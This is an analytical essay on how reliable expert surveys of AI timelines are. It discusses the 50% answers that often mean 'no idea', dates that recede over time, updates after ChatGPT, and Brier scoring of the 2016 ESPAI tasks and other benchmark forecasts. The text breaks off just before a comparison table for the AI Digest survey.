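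A respondent's other answers can help show how precise a round answer is meant to be. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that people's rounding habits stayed quite stable across waves of the same study. About half the respondents gave finer probabilities near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle. ESPAI's analysts could look for similar habits. A respondent who always answers in multiples of 50 years has probably given much vaguer dates than one who writes 12 and 17.

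An answer of 50% can also mean that the respondent has no idea, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found suspiciously many 50% answers. The excess vanished when they gave people a scale with explicit options instead of asking them to produce a number.

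In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Those who had answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know. The probabilities given by people who said this were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so their admission of ignorance was informative.

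Respondents who don't know are less likely to answer 50% when they are given a visual scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly gave 5,366 Dutch respondents either an empty box or one of two versions of a scale from 0% to 100%. People who used a scale gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially if they were weaker with numbers. Where the formats differed in validity, answers on a scale seemed slightly more valid. But Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, suggest that people who would have typed 50% to mean "no idea" will mark almost any point on a scale. This removes the peak at 50 but leaves their guesses in the data.

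ESPAI respondents type numbers into empty boxes, the format that produces the peak at 50%. Gouret (2015) warns in *What can we learn from the fifties?* that taking the 50s at face value biases any aggregate statistic. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents give a milestone a 10% chance within ten years, and the other 20 type 50% because they have no idea. The average is 18%, so the milestone looks nearer than anyone with an opinion thinks it is. If the 80 give a 90% chance for a distant year and the other 20 still type 50%, the average is 82%, lower than anyone with an opinion thinks. A respondent who doesn't know can make the group's date earlier by typing "50%" for a near year, or later by naming a far-off year.

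Few people can have used "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know" for FAOL. When ESPAI asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years, about 85% of respondents answered 30% or less. More people could have used it that way for HLMI, where the 85th percentile of answers for ten years ahead was exactly 50%. But this doesn't explain why people who give probabilities for set years put HLMI later than people who name the years themselves, because answering 50% for the early years would make their HLMI dates earlier.

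Respondents may also give round answers for reasons other than ignorance. Dovern and Glas, in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, used a survey in which Germany's central bank asked households why they had rounded their probabilities for inflation. Only 14% gave uncertainty as the reason, and they were no more uncertain than people who rounded for other reasons. Most said the round number was what they expected or that it made answering easier.

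An analyst who discarded every "20 years" and "50%" would therefore lose many considered answers along with those from people who did not know. It is better to ask respondents what they meant. In the Dutch study, half of the respondents could say whether an answer was "a relatively good estimate" or whether they had "no idea about the chances". An AI survey could add this question, which would take each person a few seconds to answer.

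### "I know no way to do it"

A respondent can also turn ignorance into a date without noticing. Asked when machines will be able to do every job, she imagines building them with the methods she knows. She can't see how, so the task feels enormous and she writes "70 years". That date reflects the limits of her own knowledge, and somebody else may be about to find a method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made this argument in a 2017 essay. One of his examples was Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

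Some of the survey results fit the idea that respondents are reporting how difficult a task feels. Questions that bring harder work to mind get later dates, and AI researchers give a later date for the automation of their own job than for HLMI. But the second result is equally consistent with researchers being right about the obstacles, since they know their own job thoroughly.

A date from a respondent who does not know how the milestone will be reached still carries some information. When a technology is a year from working, somebody can usually explain how it will work, so seeing no method is some evidence that the milestone is further off. Wright's remark is famous because it was so wrong, so it may not be typical. Davidson lists 11 ambitious projects in science and technology that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Several decades is therefore a reasonable first guess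 for a project that nobody yet knows how to finish.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often specialists still see no method shortly before one appears. By the elapsed-time formula, the chance of success within five years of 2026 is 5/75, or 6.7%. Suppose that 95% of specialists see no method when a milestone is more than five years away, and that 60% still see none when it is closer. A specialist who sees none should then lower her estimate to

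$$\frac{0.067 \times 0.60}{0.067 \times 0.60 + 0.933 \times 0.95} \approx 4.3\%.$$

A respondent could justify a probability close to zero only if nearly everyone in her position would see the method five years ahead. Someone who works with a leading company's unreleased models has more reason to assume this than someone who works on image compression.

### Why ignorance doesn't mean "not soon"

A minister who hears that the experts don't really know when AI will replace nurses may take this as a reason to think that it won't happen soon. But ignorance spreads probability over the early years as well as the late ones. This can be seen by comparing the baselines with the answers of ESPAI respondents who judged the chance of FAOL within a given number of years:

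| Years after 2023 | FAOL, median answer | Elapsed time since 1956 | Same, with Davidson's $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 20 | 2% | 23% | 5% |
| 50 | 10% | 43% | 12% |

The survey answers are well below the plain elapsed-time curve but fairly close to the curve that uses Davidson's central guess. Someone who knew only that ambitious projects usually take a very long time could have given nearly the same answers for 20 and 50 years. But neither curve gives 0% for the first ten years, so a respondent who really means zero, and isn't just rounding down, needs some specific knowledge about what stands in the way.

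Davidson similarly concludes from his model that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. To put the chance of that below about 5%, a person must have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Anyone who confidently says "not soon" has to defend that expectation or name an obstacle, as the roboticist did with dexterity.

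Ignorance isn't a reason to answer "soon" either, since even the plain elapsed-time curve gives an 87% chance that the wait will be longer than ten years. The minister therefore has a range of around 3% to 13% for the chance that the milestone arrives in the next decade. If a retraining plan is cheap and would prevent great hardship, it may be worth preparing at either end of that range.

### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

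Many respondents may not know the answer, so their forecasts may not be worth using. One objection, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts discusses in an October 2025 FAQ, is that even experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a similar case against published probabilities of human extinction from AI. On this view, attaching a probability to a year only makes a guess look like a measurement. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire because many houses have burned down, and an astronomer can date an eclipse because she has a theory of how the moon moves. Forecasters of human-level AI have no record of earlier arrivals and no established theory that predicts one.

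Grace calls the survey's numbers rough estimates and says they should often prompt urgent, more careful analysis rather than action on the exact figures. She and her colleagues also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack forecasting skills. Grace still thinks the guesses are informative because they can correct false beliefs about what researchers think. For example, people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about a catastrophe, but the survey showed that many were.

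This defence works for dates too. An official who claims that no serious researcher expects human-level AI before 2100 is wrong about researchers, whenever human-level AI actually arrives. The survey can show this as long as respondents answered honestly, even if their answers are not well founded. But that doesn't mean the official should plan around the survey's median year.

Grace's other reason is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is betting on what the technology will do. She argues that when there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide.

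She is right that decisions involve guesses, but this doesn't show that the experts' guess is the best one available. The official could use the elapsed-time formula, which is free. The number of respondents doesn't show that the experts' guess is best either. If their errors were independent and typically 30 years, the average of 1,714 answers would typically be off by less than a year. But averaging can't remove shared errors, and the 17-year gap between the two forms of the HLMI question suggests that these can be large.

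A decision-maker who is unsure how much the experts know can combine the two sources. If $w$ is the weight she gives the survey, her probability for any year is

$$P = w\,P_{\text{survey}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{baseline}}.$$

The 2023 survey gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, and the elapsed-time formula, starting from 2026, gives 14%. Any weighted average falls between those two figures, so she can plan for 2037 without deciding which source to trust more. For HLMI by 2047, the survey gave 50% and the formula gives 23%. Equal weights would give 37%, but the gap is wide enough that she has to judge how much the researchers know.

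## Whether the dates move with evidence

Asking researchers more than once makes it easier to judge how much they know. Informed researchers keep roughly the same date until something unexpected happens, then change it. Researchers with little basis for their date may postpone it as time passes, change it in response to headlines, or repeat it regardless of what has happened since the last survey.

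### Always twenty years away

Someone who answered "about 20 years" in 1986, 2006 and 2026 has predicted AI for 2006, 2026 and 2046. The wait never gets shorter, so the date recedes. If a group gives the date $m_1$ in year $s_1$ and the date $m_2$ in year $s_2$, its date recedes at the rate

$$r = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{s_2 - s_1}.$$

A rate of 1 means that the wait has not changed. A rate of 0 means that the predicted date has not changed, and a rate below 0 means that it has moved earlier.

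Both uninformed baselines give later dates as time passes. The constant-chance curve has the same median wait every year, so its median date moves one year later each year, a rate of 1. The elapsed-time curve has a median wait equal to the age of the field, which also grows by a year each year, so its rate is 2. It would have given 2076 in 2016 and 2092 in 2024.

Even an informed date can also move a little later. Scott Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without AGI and he has learned nothing else, his new median is the year in which his old curve reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between 25% and 100%. A straight line between his last two points reaches that level in 2039 or 2040. A slip of a few years therefore does not show that a forecaster was careless if they had put a lot of probability on years that have now passed. The slip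 needs another explanation if the median was decades away and the early years held little probability.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known search for receding dates. It used a database of 257 published predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions whose dates had passed without AI showed much the same pattern.

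One explanation is that 20 years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will prove her wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

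The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each prediction was justified, in which "expert authority" usually meant that an expert had given no reasons. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

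Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last.

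Even that tendency doesn't show that anyone's date receded. The predictions come mostly from different people, and a cluster around 20 years could come from a single decade. The share of predictions near 20 years would have to stay similar from decade to decade to show that dates were receding. The 15 failed predictions are also weak evidence, because the group largely excludes long waits. A prediction made in 1975 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI 37 years away or less. People who publish a date unprompted also probably think it will interest somebody.

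A repeated survey avoids most of these problems.

### The ESPAI waits

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it a median of exactly 20 years away, so the habit of predicting it in 20 years may persist. But the survey's combined date has not moved later. The table converts each round's dates into waits and adds the HLMI date each round would have given if the wait had stayed the same as in 2016.

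| ESPAI round | Years to HLMI | Years to FAOL | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait | HLMI date at a constant 45-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 120 | 2.7 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 | 2068 |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 | 2069 |

Portfolio.hu highlights the fall in the expected wait for HLMI from 45 years to 18 over eight years. The date in the last round was 27 years earlier than the one in the right-hand column, and over the whole period it moved about 2.4 years earlier per calendar year. The HLMI date hardly moved in the first six years, as an informed date would if progress were about as fast as people expected.

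The FAOL date did recede at first, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, or nearly 5 years per calendar year. It then moved 66 years earlier over the next two rounds. The same survey produced both series, so anyone who cites HLMI as proof that researchers' dates hold steady between surprises has to explain why the FAOL date didn't.

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so a date could also move because different people answered. The survey expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

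Dates for most narrow tasks also moved in the opposite direction from the HLMI date. Of 18 tasks that ESPAI had included in 2016, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. Dates for three of the four individual jobs moved later too, the exception being AI researcher. Taken at face value, respondents had come to expect HLMI sooner, even though they expected most of the tasks and jobs it includes to take longer.

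Part of this comes from the survey method. ESPAI kept every task from 2016, even if the organisers thought AI could already do it, and the fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey. If the 2016 respondents had dated a task to 2021, and AI managed it in 2020, the 2022 respondents could still only give it a date after 2022. The task would then count as "moved later" even though AI had managed it early. This mostly affects tasks with near dates and hardly affects HLMI. The rest of the movement may come from people continuing to think, for a long time, that a task such as folding laundry is "about five years off".

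### Thirteen years in fifteen months

The largest change in the HLMI date came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when it moved from 2060 to 2047. Chance is a poor explanation for this change, because among respondents who named years, Grace and colleagues found a difference that would arise about once in 10,000 surveys if opinions hadn't changed. For FAOL, the figure was about once in 200.

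In those fifteen months OpenAI released ChatGPT, public figures signed two widely reported letters about AI safety, and governments began to discuss regulation. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, infers in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the researchers were as surprised by ChatGPT as everyone else. They had expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027, but a year later they moved that date to 2025.

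The researchers may have learned from ChatGPT that a single method could handle many kinds of task, and revised their dates accordingly. The revisions fit this explanation fairly well. The wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from seven years to four, the wait for a 50% chance from 38 to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93. These cuts of 43%, 37% and 35% are about what one would expect if the researchers had concluded that AI was advancing one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

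The 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, so they had less room to move than HLMI, which moved 13 years. A cut proportional to HLMI's would have moved a task that was eight years away in 2022 about two years earlier. On average, the tasks therefore moved in the same direction as HLMI, but rather less than a general speed-up would imply.

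The dates probably didn't change just because respondents had become more enthusiastic about AI. Both groups also answered questions about what would follow HLMI, such as whether AI doing its own research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer to that question was "even chance" in both 2022 and 2023, and the medians for the related questions didn't change either. Greater enthusiasm would probably have changed these answers too.

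On the other reading, the 2022 date moved so far because respondents had little basis for it. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is one reason to think so. If people were learning when machines will be able to do everything, their dates for two versions of that event should have moved closer together. The gap did shrink in years, but only because both waits did. The ratio of the FAOL wait to the HLMI wait has grown in every round, from 2.7 to 4.1. Respondents reacted to the news by shortening whichever wait they were asked about, but the two answers became no more consistent.

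Respondents' accounts of their own work support the same conclusion. In 2022, 56% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, compared with 60% in 2023. The 2016 figure was higher, at 67%, yet the 2016 respondents gave an HLMI date 14 years later than those of 2023. The question covers whole careers, so one dramatic year would not change many answers. Still, the HLMI date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while what people reported about the areas they know best changed little.

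A simple model shows how much the two readings have in common. Suppose a respondent's new date is a weighted average of her old date and the date that the news by itself would suggest:

$$m_{\text{new}} = (1-k)\,m_{\text{old}} + k\,m_{\text{news}}.$$

If the events of those fifteen months, taken alone, pointed to 2038, then moving from 2060 to 2047 requires $k = 13/22$, or 59%, which means the respondent gave more weight to fifteen months of news than to everything she knew before. If the news pointed to 2030, $k$ would be 43%. The correct weight depends on how reliable the news is compared with the earlier belief, so someone whose earlier belief had little support should change her date a lot when good evidence arrives. A large $k$ can therefore result from learning a lot in 2023 or from having known little in 2022.

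The researchers therefore deserve credit for revising their date, but the revision casts doubt on the first date and doesn't show that the new one is reliable. The group moved its date by 13 years in response to fifteen months of news, then by another five years over the next fourteen months, and could easily move it again.

Subtracting a few more years in advance to extend the trend would be a mistake, though. A respondent who expected to say 2035 next year would have no reason to say 2042 today. A consistent forecaster's current probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed year equals the average of the probabilities she thinks she may hold later. Two large moves in the same direction might mean that respondents were slow to absorb the news, or just that there were two rounds of surprising news.

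### The same people asked again

LEAP can track how individuals' answers change, which ESPAI can't. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for AGI dates only in LEAP's eighth wave, so it has no earlier dates to compare them with. But in that wave it repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

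Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The three-quarters of the panel who count as having stayed put may still have moved by one level, which is a wide margin here, equal to the difference between credit cards and electricity. The share of experts whose most likely level was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%, and much of that growth must have come from this group.

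The individual answers are also noisy. If the changes followed a bell curve, the shares above imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a level. Random changes of that size would shift the average of 264 people by only about 0.05. Both groups' averages rose by 0.20 or more, so the panel as a whole probably responded to something. But a single panelist's change is weak evidence that her view changed, because she may only have used the scale differently that day.

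LEAP's forecasts shifted slightly in a common direction, with a lot of scatter around that shift. Guessing would have scattered the answers in both directions without moving the average, and copying old answers would have produced no scatter. The gap between experts and superforecasters also fell from 0.36 to 0.17, as expected when two groups follow the same evidence, though seeing each other's published forecasts could have had the same effect. The public's average moved least of the three, most likely because most people hadn't followed the news closely enough to revise their answers.

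### A date that turned back

Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their answers whenever they like. In 2020, they put the site's four-condition version of AGI about 50 years away. By January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they gave it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. A year later, both dates had been pushed back two years, to 2029 and 2033.

A reversal is mildly reassuring, because a crowd that only ever moved its date earlier would look as if it was following a fashion. But about half of this change comes from the passage of time. If the 25% chance was spread evenly over 2025, 2026 and 2027, about 8% of the probability lay in 2025. Once that year had passed without AGI, the forecasters had to move the 8% to later years, which by itself puts the 25% mark a year later and the 50% mark most of a year later. The remaining year or so has to come from disappointing news, new forecasters,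 or second thoughts about the robotics condition, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict.

Other forecasters moved their dates earlier around the same time as ESPAI's respondents. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by the late 2040s. The following year Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, which was considerably earlier than its own 2022 forecast. Samotsvety's members are unusually interested in AI, so the year they were asked is not the only difference between the two groups.

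Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because dates from surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. This agreement on direction is stronger evidence than a shift in one survey, but much weaker than three independent findings would be, because the people behind all these methods watched the same products come out and read one another's forecasts.

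### Doubt and disagreement

Forecasts can also be compared across people at a single moment. Panelists who all had firm knowledge of a milestone would give narrow ranges that were close together. If they all knew nothing and admitted it, they would give much the same very wide range, and nearly all the variation would come from each person's own uncertainty. Large disagreement therefore means that at least some people are surer than the evidence justifies, unless they know things the others don't.

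LEAP's split between doubt (49%) and disagreement (51%) means that the average expert's own range is only $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, as wide as the whole panel's combined range. An expert who thought her colleagues were as likely to be right as she is would have to make her range about 1.4 times as wide.

Experts disagree widely on some questions. Asked what share of 2040 sales revenue from newly approved American drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter of experts said more than half and the bottom quarter said less than 10%. Professional background accounts for little of this disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, and few were statistically significant.

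*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics, then at developing AI, and would eventually develop AI autonomously. They disagreed about what would happen next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Inside knowledge or self-selection could explain this difference.

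Inside knowledge can't fully explain the disagreement that Sarma and colleagues describe among people with the same data, because such disagreement also occurs between people with similar training in the same organisation. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if experts with the same skills and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't derive from the skills and experience, so others should discount them.

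That goes too far for the near term, where the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed, but it is more convincing for distant dates. Two engineers who accept the same measurements of last year's progress can still disagree about whether the trend will last for twenty years, because the measurements don't settle that. Their dates then differ because of assumptions they held before they saw the data, and a survey that averages their dates is averaging those assumptions.

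Written explanations can reveal those assumptions. LEAP asks panelists for their reasons, and in the first three waves experts wrote more than 460,000 words, averaging 92 words per explanation. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 16 minutes for ESPAI. If two LEAP panelists had answered 2098, an analyst could learn from their explanations that one was thinking of dexterity and the other had written "seems very hard".

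But forecasters who give a reason for a date may not have used it to reach that date. Grace noticed that the mistaken comparison by Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally tested something close to this. Predictions that rested on unexplained expert opinion looked much like the rest, and the same person might give reasons on one occasion and none on another. Kurzweil gave similar dates whether or not he mentioned trends in computer hardware.

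A panel could check the connection by asking what would change a respondent's mind before it happens. LEAP's eighth wave came close to this with a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The roboticist could say how likely a robot is to rewire an old house by 2030 ($E$), and how likely FAOL is by 2060 ($M$) in each case. Her answers have to satisfy

$$P(M) = P(E)\,P(M \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(M \mid \text{not } E).$$

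If she gives the robot a 20% chance, and gives FAOL by 2060 a 60% chance with the robot and a 10% chance without it, her overall probability of FAOL by 2060 must be $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 20%. If she has already answered 5%, either her date doesn't depend on dexterity or she hasn't worked out what it implies. If the robot arrives in 2029, the organisers can ask her again and see whether she moves to 60%.

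## How dates that have come due turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of FAOL in 2098 for decades, but the same surveys also asked about smaller milestones, such as writing simple programs or winning at poker. Many of the dates forecast for those milestones have now passed.

### Scoring a forecast

A median year is awkward to score by itself. If AI manages a task in 2022 and the median year was 2026, the forecaster hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because she gave the years up to 2026 an even chance. A probability for a fixed date is easier to judge. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

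$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated chance that AI reaches milestone $i$ by the date, and $o_i$ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

Three tasks from ESPAI's 2016 round show how this works. Rounded down to the nearest probability in the question, the median answers gave AI a 90% chance of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker within five and a half years. They gave it a 50% chance of beating the best StarCraft players and a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs. AI managed the poker and the Python but not the StarCraft, so the score is

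$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.5-0)^2 + (0.1-1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.01 + 0.25 + 0.81}{3} \approx 0.36.$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. Most of the penalty here comes from the Python task, and a different choice of three tasks could have given almost any score.

### The 32 tasks of 2016

In February 2023, Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 short-term tasks from the 2016 round. Because ESPAI calls a task feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of choosing to, he checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a result to appear. He judged that AI had managed 10 tasks and estimated that respondents had expected about nine.

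The experts' median answers scored 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away (Levermore's post gives 0.27 elsewhere), and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times nearer. Smaller shifts of 1.2 times also gave worse scores, 0.25 and 0.24. Levermore concluded that sceptics should move slightly towards the experts' dates.

However, the close match between nine and ten hides two errors that cancelled out. His estimates divide as follows:

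| Respondents' chance that AI would manage the task | Tasks | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 8 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Less than 50% | 24 | 4.1 | 6 |

Respondents had thought AI would probably manage four tasks that it failed: playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. It also managed six tasks they had not expected, including transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. Respondents had overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated it in language and code.

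Someone who knew only that AI would manage about nine of the 32 tasks, and gave every task the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than the respondents' 0.21. To test whether respondents knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks and got a score of 0.31. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles, using his table and his rounding, is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real answers, so this is weak evidence that respondents could tell the tasks apart.

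Levermore's rounding works against the respondents. They gave the Python task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten. A smooth curve through those points would be well above 10% after five and a half years, but he counted it as 10%. He also notes that laboratories may have managed some tasks without telling anyone, and that his judgements were partly subjective. His 90% range for the number of successes was 7 to 15.

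Whether the experts did better than someone who gave every task the same probability depends on how one disputed task is graded. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded the same list and agreed with Levermore on every task except one. He counted writing a good high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, and Levermore did not. If that task counts as achieved, the respondents' score rises to 0.24, while a flat 28% for every task scores 0.23.

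A wider problem is that the question was about what was "feasible", but Levermore could only see what laboratories had done. Perhaps nobody spent a year trying to build an AI that beats people at Angry Birds, so the lack of one is poor evidence that AI couldn't have done it.

### The same tasks six years later

Alexander was at first amazed by the 2016 answers. By his count, respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and Angry Birds was the only task AI hadn't managed by the year they were 90% sure it would. He then looked at the 2022 round, which repeated the questions, and found that AI had managed nine of the tasks sooner than the new respondents predicted and none later.

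"None later" means little, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no task could yet have been late. A forecast that is too slow is shown to be wrong when the milestone arrives, but one that is too fast is shown to be wrong only when its date passes without the milestone. Among the wrong forecasts it finds, an early check of a survey will therefore show a larger share that were too slow than a later check would.

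His other evidence against the 2022 answers is stronger. For eight of the nine tasks, respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed as early as it did. AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey. For example, an AI system beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but respondents in 2022 dated this to 2027. Seeing an old achievement in the survey may have confused them, but that can't explain their answers for the five tasks that ChatGPT managed about three months after the survey closed. They had expected those tasks to take 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks was also almost unrelated to the real order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

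Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for a task of a given difficulty, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, the median task's date moved three years later, about halfway between the zero years expected if respondents kept to a fixed date and the six expected if they kept to a fixed wait. If they always put a "medium" task five to ten years away, they will be right whenever the task happens to be that far off, which would make the 2016 score partly luck. Whether or not he is right, the 2016 record as it stood in late 2022 gave readers no reason to doubt the dates published that summer.

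By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 median dates from 2016 had passed. The other four were for mathematics, a bestselling novel and deciphering an unknown language. The table shows how some of the tasks turned out.

| Task | 10% chance by (2016 round) | 50% chance by (2016 round) | 50% chance by (2022 round) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
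| Write simple Python code | 2019 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good history essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023, by Alexander's grading |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2031 | 2051 | 2027 | Feasible by 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2026 | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The last two rows are the clearest additions to Levermore's list. AI proved several famous theorems in 2026, and a laboratory whose system can do that could surely win an undergraduate competition. These results are not evidence about the milestones for laundry, Lego or running a five-kilometre race, because those depend on robots.

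The median date for the theorem milestone was 40 years too late. But the same respondents gave a 10% chance that it would happen by 2026, so they had considered this outcome unlikely, though possible.

### Benchmarks that fell early

Forecasters with proven skill have also been too slow on AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for several months of forecasting and debate. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which summarises the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

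| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. They are clearly related, since better language models help with all four. In the extreme case where a single advance brings about all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four individual probabilities. The table therefore shows between one bad miss and four.

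The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to be capturing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat a rule that extends the current trend, and neither did the median of everyone's forecasts.

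LEAP's panel made a similar mistake in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years ahead of that forecast.

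However, the benchmark had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five to score 33%. The four leading models before it had each solved one (7%), and between them they had solved three different problems. A jump from three to five is much less dramatic than a jump from 7% to 33%. Also, a forecast on this question could be proved wrong early only if it was too slow. If the panel had been too optimistic about 2030, nobody would know until 2031.

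In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the best system to reach 80% success on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half on 20 April. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. About 84% of the increase the median expert expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. But METR's figure jumps whenever it tests a strong new model, so a few weeks' progress doesn't reliably show the yearly pace.

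### A group that was about right

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey at the start of 2025 that came out much better. Its 421 participants forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year, and Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results:

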